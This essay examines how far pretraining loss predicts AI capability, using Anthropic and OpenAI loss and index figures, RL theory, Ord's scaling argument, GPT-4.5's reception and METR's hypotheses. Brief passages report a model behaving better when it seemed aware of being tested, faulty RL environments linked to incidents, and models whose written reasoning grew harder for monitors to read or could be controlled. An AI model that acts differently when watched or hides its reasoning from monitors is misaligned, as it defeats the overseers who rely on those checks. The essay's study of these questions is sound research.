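| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
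| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The unreleased November model is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally. It scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, and its loss is 0.012 lower.

Loss tracks AECI more closely in the 2026 rows than it does across the three Sonnets. Across the seven 2026 models with both figures, the correlation between loss and AECI is −0.95. The two rankings match except that Opus 5.5 scores above the August internal model despite its higher loss. But Anthropic also had more time to improve its post-training with each model, so the correlation can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of better post-training. The AECI gain for a given drop in loss also varies a lot between models. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 then gained 4.8 points with a loss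 0.011 lower.

Comparing Anthropic's latest loss of 0.225 with OpenAI's 0.732 is meaningless. According to Faisal, Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Units alone can change the ranking. If OpenAI reported loss per token and Anthropic per character, and a token averaged four characters, OpenAI's loss would be 0.183 per character, lower than Anthropic's 0.225.

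Comparing percentage changes removes the units. Since mid-2024, the loss of the two companies' best models has fallen by about 19%, from 0.279 to 0.225 at Anthropic and from 0.904 to 0.732 at OpenAI. Equal percentages still don't mean equal progress, because the two test sets have different loss floors, and a 19% fall represents more progress on a text where less of the loss is reducible.

The AECI scores are easier to compare across companies. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, three points below Fable 5.2. But Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the gap may overstate Anthropic's lead.

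### How RL raises success at the same loss

RL can't change the published loss because developers measure it before RL begins. The loss would probably improve little even if they measured it afterwards, since RL rewards correct results, not accurate prediction of existing text. It might well get worse, because training a model to solve problems makes its output less like the web pages it first learned from.

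In a typical form of RL, training proceeds as follows.

1. The model attempts a problem many times, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checker, such as a program that runs the code the model has written, marks each attempt as right or wrong.
3. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers those in failed ones.
4. The cycle repeats with new problems.

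Post-training can change which of its abilities a model uses reliably. Suppose a base model knows a careful method that works 90% of the time and a quick one that works 10% of the time. If it imitates people who mostly write quick answers, it might use the careful method in only 5% of attempts and succeed 14% of the time. If RL raises its use of the careful method to 95%, its success rate rises to 86%, although the model is no better at either method.

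The model's behaviour has to change surprisingly little for this to happen. If its success rate on a problem goes from p to q, the smallest possible change in its probabilities, in nats per answer, is

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

D is the extra loss the old model has when predicting the new model's answers, compared with the new model itself. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% requires a D of at least 1.6 nats, which is 0.0016 nat per token over a 1,000-token answer. Real training changes a model by more than this minimum, but a large gain in success doesn't need a large change in per-token probabilities.

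RL also makes models reason for longer. In the loss test, a model has to assign a probability to the next token immediately. If the text says "the total comes to", the model can't stop to add up the figures. When it answers a question, it can first write thousands of tokens of working. A model with a 97% chance of getting each step right solves a ten-step problem 74% of the time. If it also learns to recheck its work and catches four out of five mistakes, it succeeds 94% of the time. Attempts that include checking are more often correct, so RL reinforces checking. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect this improvement.

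### The speed-up that began in 2024

If RL can add this much at constant loss, capability should have risen faster once developers began using it heavily. Epoch AI dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. Since then, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

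The date is less certain than the size of the change. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. It also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024. A date estimated from a few record-setting models can easily be off by several months, and Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and RL.

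OpenAI's loss hardly changed during the speed-up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better pretraining caused it. The company's ECI score rose from 128.8 for GPT-4o to 153.3 for GPT-5.2, whose loss was still close to GPT-4's.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) looks at each company separately. He argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, and because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster to begin with, it then overtook OpenAI.

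Many people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents that help write the code for new models. nostalgebraist finds this odd, because nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's similar speed-up a year earlier, when agents were much weaker. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice to four times its original pace. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI, wouldn't explain the change.

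Epoch AI's scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's score rose only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's rate of improvement appears to have more than doubled, but this figure depends heavily on the starting point, and the interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

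The account has two weak points. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, only four months after its predecessor, and it scored 7.5 points higher. Claude Opus 4, released three months later, scored just 1.2 points higher than that. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have scaled up its RL well after first using it.

Anthropic's loss also fell, from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, a period that includes the speed-up. A better base model could therefore explain part of what nostalgebraist attributes to RL. 机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.04 a year from then to the unreleased November model.

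Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.156 nat a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. According to 机器之心, they saw no comparable acceleration in the ECI. So OpenAI's capability rose quickly for more than a year while its loss barely changed, and did not rise several times faster when its loss began to fall quickly.

### Whether a better base model gains more from the same RL

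Pretraining still matters, because RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes does already. Pachocki and Raschka both describe post-training mainly as a way to bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If they are right, the gains from the two stages multiply, and a lower loss helps a developer with good RL more than one without it.

A simple model shows how. In an idealised form of RL, training rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The best solution under these rules makes every correct answer more likely relative to every wrong one by the same factor, G. With success rates p before RL and q after it,

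$$\frac{q}{1-q} = G\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If G is 100, RL raises the success rate of a base model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time to 9%, and that of one that solves it 1% of the time to 50%. The same RL therefore widens the better model's lead from less than one percentage point, too small to notice, to 41 points.

The ECI is linear in the log of the odds, so multiplying the odds by G adds the same number of points whatever the base model. The gains from RL and pretraining would therefore add on the index, even though each multiplies the other's effect on a hard test.

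The effect may be larger than this, because a better base model may also make RL work better. Suppose models get 64 attempts at each problem during training. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will solve about 47% of such problems at least once, and so have a success to learn from, while one that succeeds in 0.1% will solve only 6%. The weaker model gets no useful signal from the rest unless the developer runs many more attempts or starts with easier problems. If RL does work better for this reason, G would be larger for the better base model, and its lead would grow on the ECI too.

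OpenAI's models allow a rough test because they include two levels of loss, each with and without long reasoning. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's, and GPT-5.5's is close to GPT-4.5's. The scores are from Epoch AI.

| | Loss about 0.9 | Loss about 0.876 | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without long reasoning | GPT-4o (November 2024), 129.4 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 8.3 |
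| With long reasoning | GPT-5.2, 153.3 | GPT-5.5, 158.7 | 5.4 |

The better base model's advantage in ECI points was no larger after a year of intensive RL than before. If anything it was smaller, but the scores' intervals are several points wide, and the models also differ in ways besides loss and reasoning. The result fits the simple model, in which gains from the base model and from RL add up on the index, better than the idea that RL helps a better base model more.

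Equal steps on the index can raise a benchmark score by very different amounts. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and ARC-AGI's slope, the formula gives GPT-4o 0.5% and GPT-4.5 2.5%, a gain of two percentage points. It gives GPT-5.2 41% and GPT-5.5 68%, a gain of 27 points. A user who tried these models on hard problems would conclude that the later drop in loss mattered far more.

The pace of OpenAI's progress is another hint that RL needs better base models to keep producing gains. Its ECI scores rose 23 points a year between GPT-4o and o1, 13 between o1 and o3, and 10 between o3 and GPT-5.2, all at nearly the same loss. The rate rose to 15 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, when the loss was falling again. We would expect this pattern if RL on a base model of fixed quality brings diminishing returns. But the first step included the one-off change to long reasoning, and the periods are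 so short that a two-point error in a score would change the rates considerably.

Anthropic has related results on whether a better base model responds better to training that shapes its behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went into post-training in the same batch. According to 机器之心, an automated audit then scored their misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The scores fell as the base models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku to 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable. Kaplan attributes this to smarter base models generalising better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The audit measured conduct, so it can't show that RL adds more capability to a better base.

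A cleaner test would be to apply the same RL to checkpoints from one pretraining run. If the gain in log-odds on a set of problems were the same for every checkpoint, pretraining and RL would contribute independently. If the gain were larger at checkpoints with lower loss, a lower loss would make RL more effective. Ivanov's regression on open-weight models attributes about half of their progress to something other than a lower loss, but it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

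### Consequences for a limit on loss

Kaplan concludes that an agreement among developers not to go below a certain loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than the more capable o3, and would not have restrained the RL that made o3 stronger.

He also points out that a developer can make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. 机器之心 lists several ways from his article:

- changing how the learning rate (the size of each training update) falls at the end of pretraining
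- adding extra training objectives besides next-token prediction, or using a different one, as text diffusion models do
- leaving the format of the test text different from that of the training text.

This can happen without cheating, because once loss becomes a limit, developers have less reason to avoid training and testing choices that raise it. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a higher one does the company almost no harm. Making a model look weak on the ECI is harder, since the developer must either sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors could discover. This weakens even the one-sided reading of loss, because although a low loss suggests a capable model, a high one may mean only that the developer trained or tested it in an unusual way.

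Kaplan is also concerned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier RL. They might even move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. He thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training amplifies the resulting behaviour.

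Kaplan acknowledges a serious counterargument. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may see less of it. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining, and he still considers a cap on pretraining alone the greater risk.

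He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of capability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test the strongest unreleased models.

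## The view that small loss gains bring small practical gains

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about what loss leaves out, but both treat a lower loss as a real advance. A more sceptical view is that gains in capability shrink roughly as the loss curve flattens, so developers pay far more for each generation while the loss falls slightly and users get a slightly better model. The philosopher Toby Ord has made the argument about cost, and the usual example of a modest result is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

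### Ord's argument from the scaling law

In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss L falls as a small power of the computation C used in training:

$$L = k\,C^{-0.05}$$

Here k is a constant. If a second run is to reach half the loss of the first, its computation must grow by a factor of

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

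In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Ord points out that the 2020 charts make this look better than it is. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data, so the line runs from corner to corner. Along it, the loss only halves, from 6 to 3, while the computation grows a millionfold. Ord does the same calculation for training data and parameters, which must grow less than computation but still steeply. The last column below applies his exponents to a more modest goal.

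| Resource | Power of 1/loss at which it grows | Increase needed to halve the loss | Increase needed to cut the loss by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 20 | about 1,000,000 times | 8.2 times |
| Parameters | 13 | about 8,200 times | 3.9 times |
| Training data | 11 | about 2,000 times | 3.2 times |

Reasoning models showed the same pattern. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor. Ord notes that in computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for linear gains usually counts as brute force.

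Ord also explains why progress has felt fast anyway. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimated that each year training computation was growing fourfold and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three, which together amount to a twelvefold yearly increase. At that rate a millionfold increase takes between five and six years. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach each point on the curve, but in Ord's account they don't change the exponent. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he accepted that the law had held over many orders of magnitude but called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

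### How a loss floor changes the calculation

The 2020 formula implies that enough computation could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the Chinchilla formula includes a minimum loss above zero. Ord observes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and concludes that scaling is even worse than the 2020 law suggested.

For total loss, he is right. Chinchilla's loss was already so close to the estimated floor that no amount of computation could halve it.

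Failing to guess what nobody could predict doesn't make a model less capable, so the reducible loss is the better basis for judging returns. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computation, so the millionfold increase in Ord's example would remove more than 90% of it. Returns still diminish. The first fiftyfold increase beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 0.08 nat, and the next one lowers it by about 0.04.

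### GPT-4.5's scale and results

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called GPT-4.5 the company's largest model yet and attributed its gains to more computation and data, and to better architecture and optimisation. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unveils its new GPT-4.5 large language model* reported that OpenAI trained it with ten times the computing power used for GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement also said that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities."

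The loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a drop of 0.028 nat, or 3%. The 2020 scaling law predicts a drop of 11% for ten times the computation. The drop is still smaller than predicted if some of the loss is irreducible. Later OpenAI models reached 0.732 on the same code, so at least 0.172 of GPT-4o's loss was reducible, and GPT-4.5 removed at most 16% of that. The Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times the computation would remove roughly 30%.

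Researchers fitted both laws to general text, though, and code may behave differently. Data may also have run short. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a talk by the team, reports that good new text had become scarcer than computation. In the Chinchilla formula, training a bigger model on the same text shrinks the term for model size but not the term for data.

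OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5 alongside those for GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length. The last column shows the ratio of GPT-4.5's odds of success to GPT-4o's, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 5.7 |
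| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 2.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 2.2 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 1.4 |
| MMMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 1.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | no score | 1.3 |

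GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all seven tests. On SimpleQA, it also gave false answers 37.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. The freelance jobs it completed were worth $186,125, about a third more than GPT-4o's $138,750. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question.

### How people judged it

Expectations for GPT-4.5 were high because earlier generations had brought large jumps across many subjects. TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* reported that some people in the industry saw the model as an indicator of whether the traditional approach to training still worked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lower expectations. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful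 person, but that it "won't crush benchmarks".

GPT-4.5's price made its gains look smaller. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The company said that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might stop offering the model to developers. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model, outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas, and suggested that GPT-4.5's training data was partly to blame, since the model's knowledge ended in October 2023 and developers had since become much better at producing synthetic data. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, maintained that scaling had not reached its limits.

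Seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 and said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service. GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks and cost much less. The withdrawal is probably the best practical evidence for the sceptical view. GPT-4.5 came from the largest pretraining run in OpenAI's history, yet few customers seem to have found a use for it that justified the price.

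### Whether ten points is small

Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index, against 127 for GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's public index, the gap is 8.8 points. Whether that is small depends on what it is compared with.

- **Time.** Ivanov uses an Epoch AI estimate that the best score on the public index rises by 16.6 points a year, which makes ten points worth about seven months. METR's chart of Anthropic's models shows a recent trend of 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, which makes them worth four. But for models that don't reason at length the trend was only 6 points a year, and GPT-4.5 gained its ten points in a little over nine months.
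- **Length of task.** By the rough link between the ECI and METR's time horizon, ten points would mean tasks four times as long.
- **Test scores.** Ten points should multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by about 8 on one with ARC-AGI's. Most of the benchmarks that OpenAI published moved by less than that.
- **Other ways of gaining points.** RL and long reasoning had taken o1 and o3 further above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

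Ten points was a large gain by the standards of earlier models without long reasoning. It looked small because it took ten times the computation and came between the releases of o1 and o3.

Equal gains in ECI points may also not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. The essay similarly compares loss to reaction time in people, which is correlated with intelligence, but not linearly. If this is right, we can't tell much from a gain of "only 0.028 nat" or "only ten points" until someone translates it into tasks.

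### Why GPT-4.5 may understate the value of pretraining

Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning (RL). GPT-4.5 answered immediately, while o3-mini could write out pages of working first. o3-mini's large leads are in mathematics, science and fixing software, where working through a problem helps most. OpenAI said that pretraining and reasoning would complement each other, and that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. GPT-5.5 later scored far higher than GPT-4.5 at about the same loss, but OpenAI hasn't shown how GPT-4.5 would have done with the same RL.

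The gains were also spread across many tasks, and none of them was a jump that people would notice. AIME came closest, going from about 3 correct answers out of 30 to 11, but it was also the test on which the reasoning models were furthest ahead. According to the Weights & Biases summary, the GPT-4.5 team had found that a lower pretraining loss improved the model almost everywhere, whereas teaching it to reason better in one subject often failed to carry over to others. The scores partly fit this, since GPT-4.5 did far better than o3-mini on factual questions and freelance jobs. The summary also says that small improvements in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately, which is close to Pachocki's view. It attributes this to the link between compression and understanding but gives no measurements.

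A broad gain of this kind is easy to undervalue. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a day would rarely notice that a better model gives fewer false answers, because both models would usually be right. A company that runs a million queries a day would notice immediately, but it would also have to consider the price.

Another reply is that the step was smaller than the ones people compared it with. On a logarithmic scale, ten times the computation is only 54% of the seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If each tenfold increase added another ten AECI points, the fourfold annual growth in computation would add about 6 points a year, or about 11 with better algorithms included. Capability would keep rising steadily as long as developers could afford to keep multiplying their budgets. These figures extrapolate from one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in more than computation.

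Ord grants that the benefits of better AI may grow much faster than the technical measures of its quality, and that revenue from each generation may pay for the next. A slightly more accurate model could be worth far more if it becomes reliable enough for a company to trust it with a job. He argues only that quality scales badly with computation, and that continued scaling will eventually reach a limit such as power, chips or training data. So his argument about scaling can be correct even if the gains in usefulness are large.

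### The view since OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's 2026 figures have weakened one part of the case for this view. They show that the loss has fallen about five times as far since GPT-4.5 as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so people who took GPT-4.5 as a sign that pretraining was nearly exhausted were wrong about the loss. Raschka, who argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but hadn't reached a plateau, takes the figures as confirmation.

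Lowering the loss also took less computation than the sceptics' calculations implied. According to Faisal, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, and the group includes models that advanced the frontier. Ord's framework allows for such efficiency gains, because he counts better algorithms as a yearly reduction in cost, but these gains make the amount of computation a poor guide to how far the loss can fall.

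The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic explanation of the steep fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problems, and a model code-named Spud combined two years of accumulated research. The company could then use its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw thinks any more exciting explanation has to beat this one first. If it is correct, some of the speed came from catching up, and the loss may fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

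Ord has questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's chart is real. In other recent work, he extends the argument about cost to the methods that replaced plain scaling. He calculates that RL scales much worse than pretraining, and that most of the recent gains from reasoning came from using more computation each time a model runs. He also suggests that the cost of AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If so, returns still diminish after the switch from pretraining to RL, but on a different part of the budget.

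Ord doesn't conclude that powerful AI is far away. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026, he puts his median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He thinks the disagreement among experts justifies a range this wide.

The indexes offer some support for the sceptical view that the later loss gains, on the steep part of OpenAI's curve, brought less capability per nat than GPT-4.5's did. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, AECI rose by 3.6 points for each hundredth of a nat that the loss fell. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both reason at length, it rose by 27.4 points while the loss fell by 0.141 nat, or 1.9 points per hundredth. Some of those points came from a year and a half of better RL, so the true return on the lower loss was probably smaller still.

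But in the same period, models solved long-open mathematics problems, which Pachocki associates with a loss of about 0.76. These solutions add little to an index built from benchmarks, because a problem that no model could solve before isn't on any benchmark with a known score. GPT-6.2 Astra's points per nat therefore don't reflect the result that mattered most to mathematicians.

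## Whether equal loss means equal capability

Du and colleagues found a single curve relating loss to test scores, but their models shared a training text and an architecture. No single curve holds for the leading developers' models across companies and years. Models with equal loss can have noticeably different scores, and loss can fall faster or slower without a matching change in the pace of capability gains. A developer therefore can't determine a model's capability from its loss alone. It is still unclear why, and how much of a model's capability its loss accounts for.

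### The 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted the losses of OpenAI's models with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nat a year before that point and about 0.156 after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before and about 14% after. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

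METR's researchers think a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, so they would have expected a similar bend in measures of capability. They see none at that time in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI.

A large speed-up would show in the public ECI data, but a small one might not. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and stands at 163.1 on 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1. If OpenAI's pace on the index had doubled in February, a July model would have landed about six points above the line, just outside the 90% prediction interval. A sevenfold increase would have put it more than 35 points above. A 50% speed-up would have added about three points by July, too few to distinguish from noise.

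This check is weaker than it looks because of its timing. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss in April as GPT-4.5, so most of the drop to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 came later. Epoch AI's table uses data from 1 September and includes no Astra model. Anthropic's index does include one, and it shows OpenAI's models gaining 27.4 points in the roughly 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 points a year. The two indexes aren't directly comparable, but 17 is far less than seven times 14.

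So OpenAI's capability sped up in 2024 and its loss only in 2026.

If each drop of a hundredth of a nat in loss always added the same number of ECI points, this pattern would require odd assumptions about everything else that raises the index. For an index that rises by 14 points every year, the table shows how much of the yearly gain would then be left for other causes, such as RL and longer reasoning.

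| Assumed value of 0.01 nat (ECI points) | Yearly gain from loss, before February 2026 | Yearly gain from loss, since then | Left for other causes, before | Left for other causes, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 11.8 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 7.4 | −32.8 |

The last row is roughly the rate at which OpenAI gained ECI points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That rate would mean that everything besides pretraining was making the models worse by 33 points a year, which is absurd. Using 16.6 points a year, the newer estimate that Ivanov cites, adds only 2.6 points to the last two columns. Either a hundredth of a nat on OpenAI's code now goes with a much smaller gain in ECI than it did in early 2025, or progress from other sources slowed sharply in the same months that the loss began to fall, or both.

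### Capability points per unit of loss

Comparisons between individual pairs of models suggest the same thing. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the loss and AECI scores that Kaplan gives for OpenAI's models. The table below compares some of these with steps between models in Anthropic's own series. The last two columns give the points gained per nat of loss removed and per 1% reduction in the older model's loss.

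| Step | Loss removed (nats) | Share of the older model's loss | AECI points gained | Points per 0.01 nat | Points per 1% of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 3.1% | 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 22 | 110 | 99 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.141 | 15.6% | 27.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 | 0.029 | 10.4% | 29.4 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's November model | 0.012 | 5.1% | 6.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

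The figure for o3 is extreme and unreliable. The published losses have three decimals, so the true drop from GPT-4o could be between 0.001 and 0.003 nat, and the rate could be about 70 to 220 points per hundredth of a nat. In practice, it means the loss barely fell while the score rose a lot. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL.

The comparison between companies depends on the unit. Anthropic's latest step brought more capability per nat than GPT-4.5 did (5.8 points against 3.6), but less than half as much per percent reduction in loss (1.4 against 3.2). Because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, the table can't show which one gains more capability from better pretraining. Whether a curve bends, and when, can still be compared between companies.

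Some comparisons within a company are also unreliable. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer immediately, while o3 reasons at length, so the second row mixes a change in loss with a change in how the model works. Any row that spans a year or more has the same problem, because post-training also improved. The last row is the cleanest, because Anthropic made both models a short time apart and tested both in its best internal configuration. Even so, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the 6.9 points came from the base model.

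### METR's output-token hypothesis

On 5 December, METR published a note by its researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich with a possible explanation for the missing bend in capability. According to Techkoll, METR describes such notes as unfinished updates that have had less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent its view as an organisation.

On this view, models differ in how well they predict a single token, which the loss measures, and in how much they benefit from writing many tokens. A model that is no better at predicting the next token can still improve on benchmarks if it learns to use a long answer well, for example by trying several approaches and dropping the ones that fail. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so both kinds of progress can raise a model's score. METR thinks the balance between the two kinds has varied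 over time in OpenAI's models.

A model can make up for a weaker base model by making more attempts within one answer. Suppose two models always recognise a correct solution to a puzzle. The first solves it on 5% of attempts and can make 20 attempts per answer, so it succeeds 64% of the time. The second solves it on 10% of attempts but makes only ten, so it succeeds 65% of the time. A benchmark would rate them about equal, though the second has a much better base model.

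On this account, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 came mainly from better use of output tokens, and its progress in 2026 came more from better prediction. Overall progress continued at about the same rate because one source took over from the other. This fits the curves, but it requires gains from output tokens to slow down just as gains from prediction speed up. That timing may not be a coincidence, since a company has a limited number of researchers and chips, and those it moves to pretraining are no longer available for RL. METR's hypothesis doesn't depend on this explanation, and there is no public evidence on how OpenAI divided its computing power in those months.

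If the hypothesis is right, scores for models given the same fixed number of output tokens should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025 and then sped up in 2026, as the loss did. Epoch AI's index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, comes close to testing the first half of this prediction. The index showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, as the hypothesis predicts for a measure that leaves less room for long answers. This is only partial support, because limiting submissions doesn't limit the number of tokens a model uses to think. Epoch AI's analysis also dates from April, too early to show whether the index has sped up since.

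Epoch AI also warns against treating the change in 2024 as one event. Within a few months, developers increased the computation models use to answer, relied more on RL, and began releasing models that write out their reasoning. METR's second factor combines the effects of these changes, so even if the hypothesis is right, the factor doesn't show which of them mattered.

### The catch-up explanation

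METR's hypothesis is about the capability curve. For the loss curve, gw proposed the simpler explanation that OpenAI was working through a two-year backlog in its pretraining.

gw's evidence is partly a description of Spud by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and partly the dates. Spud appeared in about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. From the labels on OpenAI's chart and public reports of its mathematics results, gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves enough time for one or more larger runs, possibly overlapping. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

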